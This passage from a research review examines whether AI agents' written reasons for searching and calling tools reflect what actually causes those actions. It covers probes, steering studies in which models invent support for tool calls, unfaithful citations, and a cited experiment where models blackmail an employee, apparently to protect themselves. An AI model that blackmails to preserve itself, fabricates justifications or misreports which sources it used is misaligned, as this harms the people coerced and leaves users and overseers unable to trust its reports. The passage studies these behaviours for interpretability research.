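The four models could reliably answer 69% to 74% of TruthfulQA questions without searching, so if they had searched at random, the same share of their searches would have been unnecessary. All four did somewhat better than that. Llama-3.1-8B searched about twice as often when it needed to as when it didn't, while Qwen3-4B searched about equally often either way. A lack of knowledge may therefore be one cause of these searches, but it can't be the main one.

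TruthfulQA is also an unusual test, because its questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. Under Cheng and colleagues' definition, a model that confidently repeats a misconception needs to search, even if nothing inside it indicates that it lacks the answer. This could explain why the models skipped many necessary searches, but not why they made so many unnecessary ones.

### Does the model register the need?

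A model might search because it doubts an answer it could have given correctly. To look for this doubt, Cheng and colleagues split the process into two stages, x → z → a, where x is the question, z is the model's internal assessment of whether it needs a tool, and a is its action. They trained one linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether it actually needed the tool, and another to predict whether it would call the tool.

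The probes could often read both properties, though need was harder to read on TruthfulQA than on arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues then compared the directions the two probes had learned. If a model's assessment of need determined its action, the directions should roughly agree. They were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last word of the question, just before the model begins its response. The same was true of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

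This is weaker evidence of a disconnection than it sounds. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the result shows only that the probes found no link at that point, and there may have been one earlier. In the two Qwen models, the directions partly aligned in the middle layers on arithmetic, and doubt could have influenced the decision there.

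Cheng and colleagues also treated the need probe's prediction as the model's own assessment, and compared it with both the actual need and the model's action. In most cases where Qwen3-8B's or Llama-3.1-8B's action didn't match its need, the probe had correctly predicted whether the model needed the tool, but the model did the opposite. This often happened even when the probe was close to certain. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

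"Knowing" may be too strong a word, because the model may never use the information the probe detects. Cheng and colleagues accept that this part of their evidence is only correlational.

The probe also made many errors. A further experiment forced the models to follow it on questions it hadn't been trained on. On TruthfulQA, this cut the mismatch from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the models had to follow the probe, the remaining mismatch must be the probe's own error. Never searching would have been wrong on about 26% of the full set for Qwen3-8B and 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, so for Qwen3-8B the probe was only modestly better than that rule.

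If Cheng and colleagues are right, an agent that writes "I don't know this, so I'll search" could be correct that it doesn't know the answer but wrong that this is why it searches.

### Why another study finds the need easier to read

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a much clearer signal in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. They tested probes on six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, using tasks of their own design. The probes scored 0.89 to 0.96 on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random task that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

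The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Sun and colleagues' easy factual questions include one about the capital of France. Their hard ones ask about things they invented, such as the "coolant class" of "Taskforce Nimbus-73", so no model could have seen the answers in training. Their hard arithmetic uses numbers in the billions and trillions. A probe could do well on these tasks by recognizing strange names and long numbers, without detecting anything about what the model knows. Cheng and colleagues similarly say of their own results that a long sum looks difficult, but the wording of a factual question gives little sign of whether a model can answer it.

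Sun and colleagues also trained probes on six ordinary question sets, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where the scores fell to between 0.64 and 0.84. They tested only one model on these sets, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They also compared their probe with one trained to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At one setting, accuracy was 84.8% with their probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe, with about the same number of tool calls. They say this doesn't establish that their probe is independent of surface signs of difficulty.

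The two studies also label need differently. Sun and colleagues label a task by whether the model succeeds without tools, while Cheng and colleagues count tools as unneeded only if the model succeeds in all ten runs. The ten-run rule puts many nearly reliable answers in the "needed" group, even though they are hard to tell apart from fully reliable ones. AUROC and the correlation that Cheng and colleagues report are also different measures, so the gap between the headline figures exaggerates the disagreement. Both studies find some signal of need in the activations and find that models often fail to act on it. For ordinary factual questions, the signal seems moderate at best.

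### What happens when the model is asked

Cheng and colleagues also asked each model whether it needed a tool. The model answered "yes" or "no" and was then told to answer the original question.

The answers correlated weakly, if at all, with actual need. On TruthfulQA, the correlation was 0.19 for Qwen3-4B, 0.05 for Qwen3-8B and slightly negative for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every question. On arithmetic, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.23.

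Even so, the models mostly acted in line with what they had said. On arithmetic, they contradicted their own "yes" or "no" in 2% to 20% of cases, although on TruthfulQA Qwen3-4B did so in 36%. Being asked also changed their decision about the tool on 18% to 49% of arithmetic problems and 21% to 35% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with answering directly. Llama-3.1-8B made 220 searches when answering directly, but none after saying "no" every time it was asked.

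A model's statement about whether it needs to search can thus affect what it does, even when the statement is a poor guide to whether it has the answer. Cheng and colleagues expected this, because the "yes" or "no" becomes part of the text from which the model continues. An agent that writes "I need to find out" and then searches may therefore be searching partly because it wrote that sentence, even if it already had the answer.

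Sun and colleagues told their models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, which is closer to what a retrieval agent does. The two Llama models wrote that they intended to call a tool but almost never produced a valid call, and the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. In Wang's poker experiments, models nearly always did what they had just decided to do, but evidently this doesn't hold for every model and format.

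Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" cut the average number of calls by just 0.06 per task, so we can't assume that Search-R1 follows the similar condition in its own prompt.

### Do larger agents search for what they already know?

The evidence above covers single questions and mostly small models. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines much larger agents on long searches. It uses BrowseComp, a set of questions that describe something obscure through a chain of clues, and BrowseComp-Plus, a version with a fixed library of documents.

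Its first diagnostic is a closed-book test. MiniMax M2.5, an open model with 230 billion parameters, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools. A question counted as answered if any of four attempts was correct, and the models were told to make their best guess when unsure. The test therefore shows that the models often include the right answer among their guesses, but not that they know it. Cheng and colleagues require ten correct answers out of ten, so by their standard the models would still need to search for many of these questions.

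For the second diagnostic, the researchers traced whether each query's key information first appeared in the agent's own reasoning or in retrieved text. In every model they examined, more than half of the queries originated in the agent's reasoning, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. The agents often proposed a candidate and then looked it up.

The same analysis measured how often agents used supporting evidence after finding it, counting evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. Agents used it only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time. This measure misses evidence that an agent used later or without mentioning it, and it could wrongly count a fact that the agent already remembered. Still, a reader following these trajectories would usually not see supporting evidence mentioned soon after the agent found it.

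For the third diagnostic, the researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer and left the search tool working. Six models averaged 6.2%, down from 26.1% closed-book, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 8.0%, down from 44.5%. If the agents had searched only for show, they should have scored about as well as they did closed-book.

*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search to confirm their guesses and go wrong when they can't. That is plausible, but the instructions also differed: the closed-book prompt asked for a best guess, while the default search prompt told agents to cross-check their findings and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that abandons a correct guess because it finds no support for it is marked wrong, even though it followed the prompt. Under either explanation, the search results clearly influenced the answers.

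The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Eleven models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Subtracting each model's scores gives drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, although the paper's abstract gives 25 to 40. People using web search solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp, so the new questions are probably not much harder to research.

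An agent that says "I need to find out" about these recent facts would be right for nearly every question and every model tested. Many runs on BrowseComp ended after very few steps, as one would expect if the agent already had a candidate answer and only needed to confirm it. Such short runs were much rarer on the new questions. The two sets contain different questions, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that how long these agents search depends on what they already know.

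### Do later queries draw on what the agent found?

If an agent searches to fill a gap, its later queries should build on the earlier results. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, looked for this in 14.4 million search requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for research. The logs contain the queries but not the agents' thoughts, or which models sent them. Ning and colleagues ran the queries again to recover the results, and measured

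term adoption = new query words found in retrieved text / all new query words,

where a word is new if it wasn't in the previous query. On average, 54% of new words appeared somewhere in the text that the agent had retrieved so far. The figure was 78% when the agent narrowed its query and 21% when it nearly repeated it. The low figure for repeats is partly a product of the definition, since a query with no new words scores zero.

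The opera house run shows how little we can infer from this score about the agent's reasons. Its second query, "Jørn Utzon Pritzker Prize", has four new words. If passage 1 gives the architect's full name and doesn't mention the prize, the score is 2/4, or 50%. "Pritzker" and "Prize" came from the user's question. A model that could already name Utzon before searching could have sent the same query and received the same score. Ning and colleagues also say that a high score doesn't establish causality.

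For the same reason, their 54% doesn't contradict the finding in *LiveBrowseComp* that most queries start from the agent's own ideas. A name can first appear in the agent's reasoning and also turn up in a retrieved document.

In sessions that sought facts, about a third of the steps nearly repeated the previous query, and this share rose to 43% by the ninth step. Across all sessions, near-repeats returned mostly the same documents. An agent may still lack the answer when it repeats a query, but that doesn't explain why it would search for the same thing again.

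### Isn't checking a good reason to search?

An agent might reasonably search even when it could answer from memory. Cheng and colleagues can check its answers against a key, but the model can't. A model that gives the wrong year in all ten runs may be just as confident as one that gives the right year every time. Facts also change, and users often want a source. A search that is unnecessary by the ten-run definition can therefore still be good practice, so the mismatch rates don't measure how often agents make bad decisions.

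Wanting to check an answer is a different reason to search from not having one. "I think it was 2003, but I'll check" tells the reader that the agent already has an answer and what it is, whereas "I need to find out" implies that the answer will come from the search. A reader who knew that the agent was checking would want to know whether it searched for the year Utzon won the Pritzker Prize or for "Utzon Pritzker 2003", which is more likely to return pages that agree with that answer, and what the agent would have answered if the search had found nothing.

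Once the experimenter supplies the year from a trustworthy source, an agent that searched because it lacked the year should stop searching for it, but one that searched to check its own answer may well search anyway. An agent that checks its answers sensibly should also search most often when its closed-book answers vary.

On TruthfulQA, Cheng and colleagues' four models did not search on 57% to 74% of the questions they sometimes got wrong, but did search on 17% to 34% of those they always got right. Confidence in popular misconceptions may account for some of the missing searches. Still, if the models were searching to check their answers, they often checked answers that were already reliable.

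The larger agents on BrowseComp often proposed a candidate before looking for support, so checking a guess explains their searches better than lacking the answer does. If such an agent wrote down its guess and its doubts about it before searching, its stated reason would be closer to what it was doing. A closed-book run could then show whether it usually makes that guess.

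## Is the decision to search made before the reasons are written?

Suppose an agent cannot give the year of Utzon's prize from memory, writes "I need to find the year", and searches. A closed-book run confirms that it cannot give the year, and the query fits the thought. The thought may still have had no effect on the decision to search, because the model may have already been set to search before it wrote anything. Esakkiraja and colleagues asked whether a model's decision to call a tool, of any kind, comes before or after its reasoning.

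If the agent decides to search before it writes its reason, the reason isn't thereby false. If it decided to search because the year was missing, "I need to find the year" is true even though it was written after the decision. But someone reading the thoughts would not be watching the agent decide, and changing the thoughts wouldn't change the search.

### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

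Esakkiraja and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, open reasoning models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on two sets of requests. Each prompt contains a request and descriptions of any available tools. The model reasons, then either calls a tool or replies in words. The first set, When2Call, includes requests that a tool can fulfil, requests that need no tool, requests that leave out a necessary detail, and requests that none of the tools can fulfil. The second, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a tool can fulfil with requests that match none of the tools.

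The researchers recorded the models' activations at the last position before the reasoning, at several points during it, and at its end. They trained linear probes at each position to predict whether the model would call a tool. Unlike probes for search necessity, these had to predict the model's actual choice, even when it was wrong.

Before any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and test, and above 0.95 for three. The scores fell at about the 5% point of the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning agreed with the one made at the end in over 80% of cases.

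That agreement is less impressive given that about 57% of When2Call requests require a tool, so a probe that always predicted a call would presumably be right more than half the time. Where the early and final predictions disagreed, either the early probe was wrong about the model's state or the model's decision changed during reasoning. The two predictions agreed less often in gpt-oss-20b, a larger model that the researchers tested only with probes.

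### Pushing the model towards a call

To test whether the early state affects the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering. They averaged the activations just before the reasoning over runs that ended in a tool call (μ₊) and over runs that didn't (μ₋), and took the difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Adding αv to the activations pushes the model towards a call when α is positive and away from one when α is negative. The researchers tested each push on 100 new requests where the model had originally done the opposite. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the greatest strength, with reasoning switched on.

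| Model and test | Pushed away from a call | Pushed towards a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction that separates true from false statements in ProntoQA, a set of logic problems. This flipped no decisions, so the results can't be due to steering in just any direction.

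But the experiment doesn't isolate the moment before the reasoning. Although the direction v comes from that moment, the researchers added it while the model read the prompt and at every word it wrote, including when it chose whether to call the tool. A flip therefore shows that this direction influences tool calls, not that the model had decided before it began reasoning. A cleaner test would add v only at the last position before the reasoning.

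The reasoning also seems to have helped produce the flips. When pushed towards a call on When2Call, Qwen3-4B flipped in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. If the reasoning only described a decision already made, switching it off should have made little difference. Perhaps the push changes each sentence slightly and later sentences build on the change, though longer output also gives the push more words to act on.

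In all eight comparisons, the models had originally reasoned longer about the requests that flipped than about those that didn't, although in one the difference was tiny. Steering may therefore work best on decisions that the model hadn't settled in advance.

### What the model writes after a flip

When steering flips a decision, we know part of the real cause, which we usually don't. The researchers had two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare the reasoning with and without steering and sort the changes into six categories.

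In one case the user writes "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B writes in its reasoning that it can't play music, and it tells the user so. With steering, its reasoning identifies the same problem but concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100, and the model does that. This is an example of "constraint override", in which the model acknowledges an obstacle and dismisses it for a weak reason. In "confabulated support", the model invents facts, default values or user wishes to justify the action.

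Across the four combinations of model and test, the judges agreed on the category for 161 decisions that flipped to a call. They classified 108 of these as confabulated support and 48 as constraint override, or 97% in total. They also agreed on 88 flips away from a call. In these, the reasoning more often wavered or hedged at length, or argued smoothly for the new action. For example, Qwen3-4B normally took five sentences to decide to look up a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. When steered, it questioned whether the city name needed a state, then asked the user for more information.

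Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalizes the flip. This seems right for these runs, and it shows that a model can write ordinary-looking reasons for a tool call that had another cause. The result is weaker evidence about normal runs. Most of the requests on which they induced calls had no suitable tool or lacked a necessary detail, so the model had few good reasons to give. In a normal run, the state that disposes the model to call a tool may include good reasons for calling it.

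The steered model also sometimes corrected itself. When a user asked for an application's name and version, it first wrote that it needed a weather function. It then went through the available tools, found none that fit, and did not make a call.

### A switch that depends on one verb

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the decision itself in more detail, using Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. In this setup, the first thing the model writes is either a marker that opens a tool call or an ordinary word.

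The researchers wrote pairs of coding prompts that differ in a single verb. The model opens a tool call when asked to "save" a function in a file, but replies in text when asked to "explore" the function. They kept 500 pairs in which changing the verb changed the model's decision, and used 300 for analysis and 200 for testing.

They then used activation patching, copying the activations at one layer and position from a "save" run into the matching "explore" run. Copying layer 24 of the model's 36 at the last position of the prompt produced a tool call on every test prompt. They also averaged the difference between the two kinds of run and called the result the tool-call vector. Adding it raised the call rate on "explore"-type prompts from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on "save"-type prompts from 100% to 0%.

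The vector also worked for web search. Gong and colleagues kept its direction, adjusted its size, and tested it on 100 pairs of prompts with a search tool. It again started or stopped the call every time, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. In long agent conversations about telecoms, with 16 to 43 tools available, the original vector stopped 37% of the calls and produced a call in 70% of the turns that had none without it. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in six other models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, though the effects varied in strength.

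Gong and colleagues also asked where the tendency to call a tool comes from. The prompt contains role instructions, a description of the tool, and a format template that shows how to write a tool call. They removed these parts and measured the average probability of a call, using neutral verbs such as "handle" and analysis verbs such as "explore".

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
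|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| No tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| No format template | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

When given only the format template, the model tries to call a tool almost every time, even though the prompt doesn't describe any tool. The template therefore makes calling a tool the default, and some requests suppress it. Gong and colleagues traced much of this suppression to layers 21 to 23, where analysis verbs activate features that oppose the tool-call vector. Switching off five of these features raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3% to 25.5%.

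Whether the model calls the tool still depends on the request and the tool. Greetings and unrelated questions produced no calls, even with the template. The verb "review" led to a call 4% of the time when the tool wrote files, but 100% when it submitted reviews.

### An explanation that agents don't give

If search works the same way, a faithful answer to "why did you search?" might be "The prompt format made me likely to call a tool, and nothing in your question stopped me." Agents are not known to give reasons like this. They write "I need to find out" whether or not a gap in their knowledge affected the decision.

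A deployed agent usually has the same format in its prompt for every question, so the format could explain why it searches often, but not why it searched on one question and not another. To explain the difference, the agent would have to identify what about the question suppressed its default of searching or left it in place. Its own doubt about the answer could be one such factor.

The default may also be weaker for factual questions than for coding tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B searched on only about a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions. Agents such as Search-R1 may have a stronger default, since reinforcement learning made Search-R1 search more often. However, Gong and colleagues didn't test any agent trained specifically to search.

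### What does an early prediction show?

Gong and colleagues' results show that a model's decision can be predicted from its causes before the model makes it. A probe could tell the two kinds of verb apart by layer 1, with a score above 0.9. Because they had kept only pairs in which the verb determined the outcome, the same probe would also predict the decision. But the state that controls the call mostly forms later, in layers 20 to 23.

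Esakkiraja and colleagues' early probes could have succeeded in the same way. A probe that detects that none of the tools fits the request can predict that the model won't call one, even if the model uses its written reasoning to decide this. As with probes for search necessity, a probe on a search agent might only detect how difficult a question looks.

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, found further evidence that information a probe can read from a model needn't control the model's decision. They tested six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and predicted unnecessary and missed tool calls from the end of the prompt, with scores of about 0.90 to 1.00. Some of their probes used only one or two neurons. But randomly chosen sets of neurons predicted the errors almost as well as selected ones, and changing the neurons the probes relied on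 had no clear effect beyond that of the controls.

When Ke and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, the best place to read the decision moved from the end of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. The models also made fewer unnecessary calls but missed more necessary ones, so reasoning must have changed some decisions. Sun and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they asked Qwen3-1.7B to reason first. It skipped some unnecessary calls on easy tasks, but skipping calls on hard tasks lowered its accuracy.

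*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where reasoning made search worse. In one, the agent settled on a guess while reasoning and changed its query to confirm it. Without reasoning, it sent a neutral query and succeeded in one search. In another, the agent reasoned that a document was inaccessible and never searched for it. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often this happens, but they show that reasoning can change whether an agent searches and what it searches for.

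Running the same prompt repeatedly can reveal decisions that the model can't have made before reasoning. The model's activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run, apart from tiny numerical differences. If it searches in some runs and not in others, the difference must come from the reasoning or from chance in the final choice. Researchers could run each question twenty times and count the runs in which the agent searches, without access to the model's weights. If the agent searches every time, the test is inconclusive, because the reasoning might reliably lead to a search.

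None of this evidence comes from agents trained to search over many steps. In function calling, the model mainly has to judge whether a listed tool fits the request, while a search agent also has to judge whether it already knows enough. Before its second search, it also has new passages to consider, and a prediction made before the first thought could not have been based on them.

### Changing the written reasoning

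Other researchers have changed the reasoning itself, and found that it can strongly affect what an agent does.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a text maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four directions. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 0.35 to the move it eventually made, only a little above the 0.25 expected by chance. By the final quarter, this had risen to 0.92. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning.

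In this task, the model decided on a move after it began to reason but well before it wrote the decision down. When the text contained a clear commitment, the model's preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). During that stretch, the model would have appeared to a reader to be still deliberating.

Okcu and colleagues also took reasoning from one decision and inserted it into the prompt for another. The model then gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the inserted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. Adding one sentence that endorsed the model's second choice changed its decision every time the original move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the decision in 9.6% of cases.

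Steering hardly worked here. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction. This seems to contradict what Esakkiraja and colleagues found, but the interventions were very different. Okcu and colleagues changed the activations of at most 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, while Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout the run. The text edits also had an advantage, because Okcu and colleagues made the model choose immediately after the new sentence, so it had no chance to reject the sentence as it might otherwise have done.

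*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studied a task that requires more reasoning. Agents had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They occasionally received a message that a file's lock had changed, but the message didn't give the new state, so they had to work it out from the history. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned before each action, the rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

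Mouseli and Moayedi then tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Replacing it with the same number of dots didn't give the same benefit, and neither did an accurate table showing which files were locked. When they supplied reasoning written for a history with one lock changed, the agent followed that reasoning even though it contradicted the history in its prompt.

A search agent has a similar task when it combines the user's question with what it has found to work out what is still missing. If the thought it writes at this step contains a mistake, its next query may follow the mistake even though the correct information is still in its context. The thought would then be a cause of that query.

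### Easy decisions and hard ones

Whether written reasoning matters seems to depend on how hard the task is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two multiple-choice tests, MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. It used the open models DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, which are much larger than the models in the tool-calling studies.

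At each point in the reasoning, a probe predicted the model's final answer from its activations, while another language model tried to identify the answer from the text alone. On MMLU, the probe could often predict the answer long before the other model could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, the two improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between these rates, so a score near 0 means they were about the same. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its gap was also smaller on the harder test.

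*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also finds that reasoning is informative until the model commits to an answer, and that later steps seem to have no causal influence on that answer.

These studies concern answers rather than searches, but they suggest that an agent's thoughts are more likely to matter when a decision is hard. The first search in the opera house run is probably an easy decision, especially if training has made searching the normal first move. Deciding what to try after a failed search, or whether two conflicting sources justify another search, is harder.

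Model size may matter too. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues could predict the largest model's answers earlier than those of smaller models in the same family. If this also applies to search, more capable agents may make more of their decisions before they write any reasons. The evidence for frontier search agents is only indirect.

### Resampling a stated reason

Testing a single thought by editing it is difficult because a model may ignore a sentence it would never have written, or restate an idea that the experimenter has removed. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) deal with both problems by resampling. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and compare continuations that express the same idea as the original sentence with those that don't.

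For a decision to search, the effect of a stated reason would be

effect = P(search | the model writes the reason) − P(search | it writes something else instead).

If the idea returns later, they resample again. They define an idea's resilience as the number of attempts needed to remove it for good, and measure the idea's effect using only runs where it is completely absent.

They applied this to four open reasoning models in a scenario where a model blackmails an employee, apparently to protect itself. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. So the models' stated motive was plausible but did little to cause their behaviour. In a search agent, "I need to find out" could also have little effect, while "I'll search for the architect" has a large effect,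 partly because it is so close to the action.

Macar and colleagues also compared resampled sentences with handwritten ones meant to discourage blackmail. The handwritten sentences had little effect, while some resampled ones with the same meaning eliminated the blackmail. This result weakens the test described earlier, in which an experimenter replaces a thought with a contradictory one. If the agent still searches, the original thought may have been irrelevant to the decision, or the agent may have disregarded a replacement that didn't fit.

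Resampling works less well when a thought is predictable. *Thought Anchors* (2025) shows that the context sometimes leads the model to write much the same sentence every time. If nearly every continuation of the opera house run begins "I need to find the architect", few runs will lack that reason and be available for comparison. A method in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) may help with redundant reasons. It alters the numbers in a reasoning step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too. A step that matters only in the second case may have been a backup for something the model had already worked out.

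Early dispositions can also affect the answer through the written reasons. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 runs in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, then copied progressively longer parts of its reasoning into prompts without the hint. The more reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint had evidently influenced the reasoning gradually, and the reasoning then influenced the answer.

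A search agent's prompt format could have the same kind of effect. It might make the agent less likely to write "I already know this" and more likely to write "I should check", which could then lead to a search. The thoughts would be real causes of the search, but the agent would not have mentioned the format that shaped them.

Researchers could test this by steering an agent towards searching, copying the resulting thought into an unsteered run, and letting the agent continue. If it searched more often than it did after its own thoughts, the written thought would be at least partly causing the decision to search. If its search rate didn't change, the steering must have worked mainly through something other than the text.

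## Did the agent use the sources it cites?

In the opera house run, the agent answered "2003 [2]". A reader who finds the year in passage 2 can tell that the passage supports the answer, but not whether the agent used it. The agent may have answered from memory, since large agents on BrowseComp often proposed a candidate before looking it up.

### Support and use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate the two questions (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation). They call a citation of document a for statement s faithful if it meets three conditions:

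- a is one of the documents the model retrieved,
- a supports s,
- a had a causal effect on s.

The second condition is citation correctness, which most evaluations measure. Citation faithfulness requires all three.

In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1, 2]". Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, while document 2 only praises Berlin's nightlife. The citation of document 2 is incorrect, as anyone who reads the document can see. The citation of document 1 is correct. The model may have read the answer there, or it may have post-rationalized, meaning that it already knew the answer and then looked for a document that agreed.

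Someone who checks whether a cited document supports an answer compares the two texts. Those texts are the same whether the model read the answer in the document or remembered it, so a more careful reader or a better judge model can't tell which happened.

Whether the model used a document can matter even when the document supports the claim, though a reader might not care. Wallat and colleagues point out that documents in law and medicine can be hard to interpret, so people may rely on a citation as a sign that the model took its answer from the source. A model that has already settled on its answer and looks only for supporting documents could also pass over one that contradicts the answer, without the reader noticing.

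Some cases fall in between. Suppose an agent guesses 2003 from memory, then finds passage 2, and would have dropped the guess without it. The passage affected the answer, so the citation meets the third condition. Agents that search to confirm a guess may therefore cite more faithfully than the order of events suggests.

Many papers use "faithful" for the second condition alone. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), for example, defines "cited claim faithfulness" as the share of cited claims that the cited source supports. An agent could score 100% on that measure while answering entirely from memory.

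In some systems, the model writes a complete answer, and a separate step then finds documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, since they can't reflect how the model produced the answer. Citations that a model writes along with its answer may be faithful, so those are the ones worth testing.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues argue that adding irrelevant material to the documents shouldn't change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They test this by planting such material.

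1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a few words from a cited statement and adds them to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for it.
3. The model answers again, and the experimenter checks whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

They tried this on a compressed version of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, with five passages for each. The copied text was usually two to four tokens long, often just a name such as "Emperor penguin".

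Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, in 55% when the model had cited it for something else, and in 12% when the words were planted in a random document. The paper's headline claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness uses the highest of these figures.

That headline is too strong. The researchers could find the old statement in the new answer only 63% to 70% of the time. The 12% is 116 out of 936 cases, but they had built 1,344, so the percentages seem to leave out the rest. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so it may sometimes have cited the altered passage alongside the original, which is a smaller fault than replacing the original. The researchers also didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same passages with nothing planted in them.

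### A repetition with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that missing comparison. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and required it to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so it could move a citation to another passage but couldn't add a second one. They copied the four consecutive words with the most characters from each cited sentence.

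In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, from an article on Ledger that describes the role. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there.

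To find out how many such citations the planted words caused, they compute an attributable rate:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The first term is how often the model cites the altered passage, and the second is how often it cites that passage in the same context without the planted words.

The second term has to be zero for a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model repeats its original answer because Khan and Bhuyan had it always choose its most likely next word. They had to measure the second term for passages brought in from a different question, and the models cited such passages in only 17 of 7,625 control cases.

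The table gives the attributable rates. The first three question sets use Wikipedia and the fourth uses other web pages.

| Question set | Words planted in an uncited passage retrieved for the question | Words planted in a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% |

Khan and Bhuyan treat the first column as their main result, but the second is probably safer evidence because its passages come from other questions and will rarely support the claim. The only stated requirement for a passage in the first column is that the model didn't cite it, so it may also support the claim, as passage 4 does in the opera house run. If so, moving the citation to it is hardly a mistake. This is most likely to happen on Natural Questions, where all five passages came from a single document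 for 37% of the questions.

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. For these, Khan and Bhuyan first counted a citation of the altered passage anywhere in the answer, which gave rates of 79% to 90%. Without planted words, the rate was 100%, because they had chosen only passages that were already cited. Subtracting this 100% gives an attributable rate between −10 and −21 percentage points.

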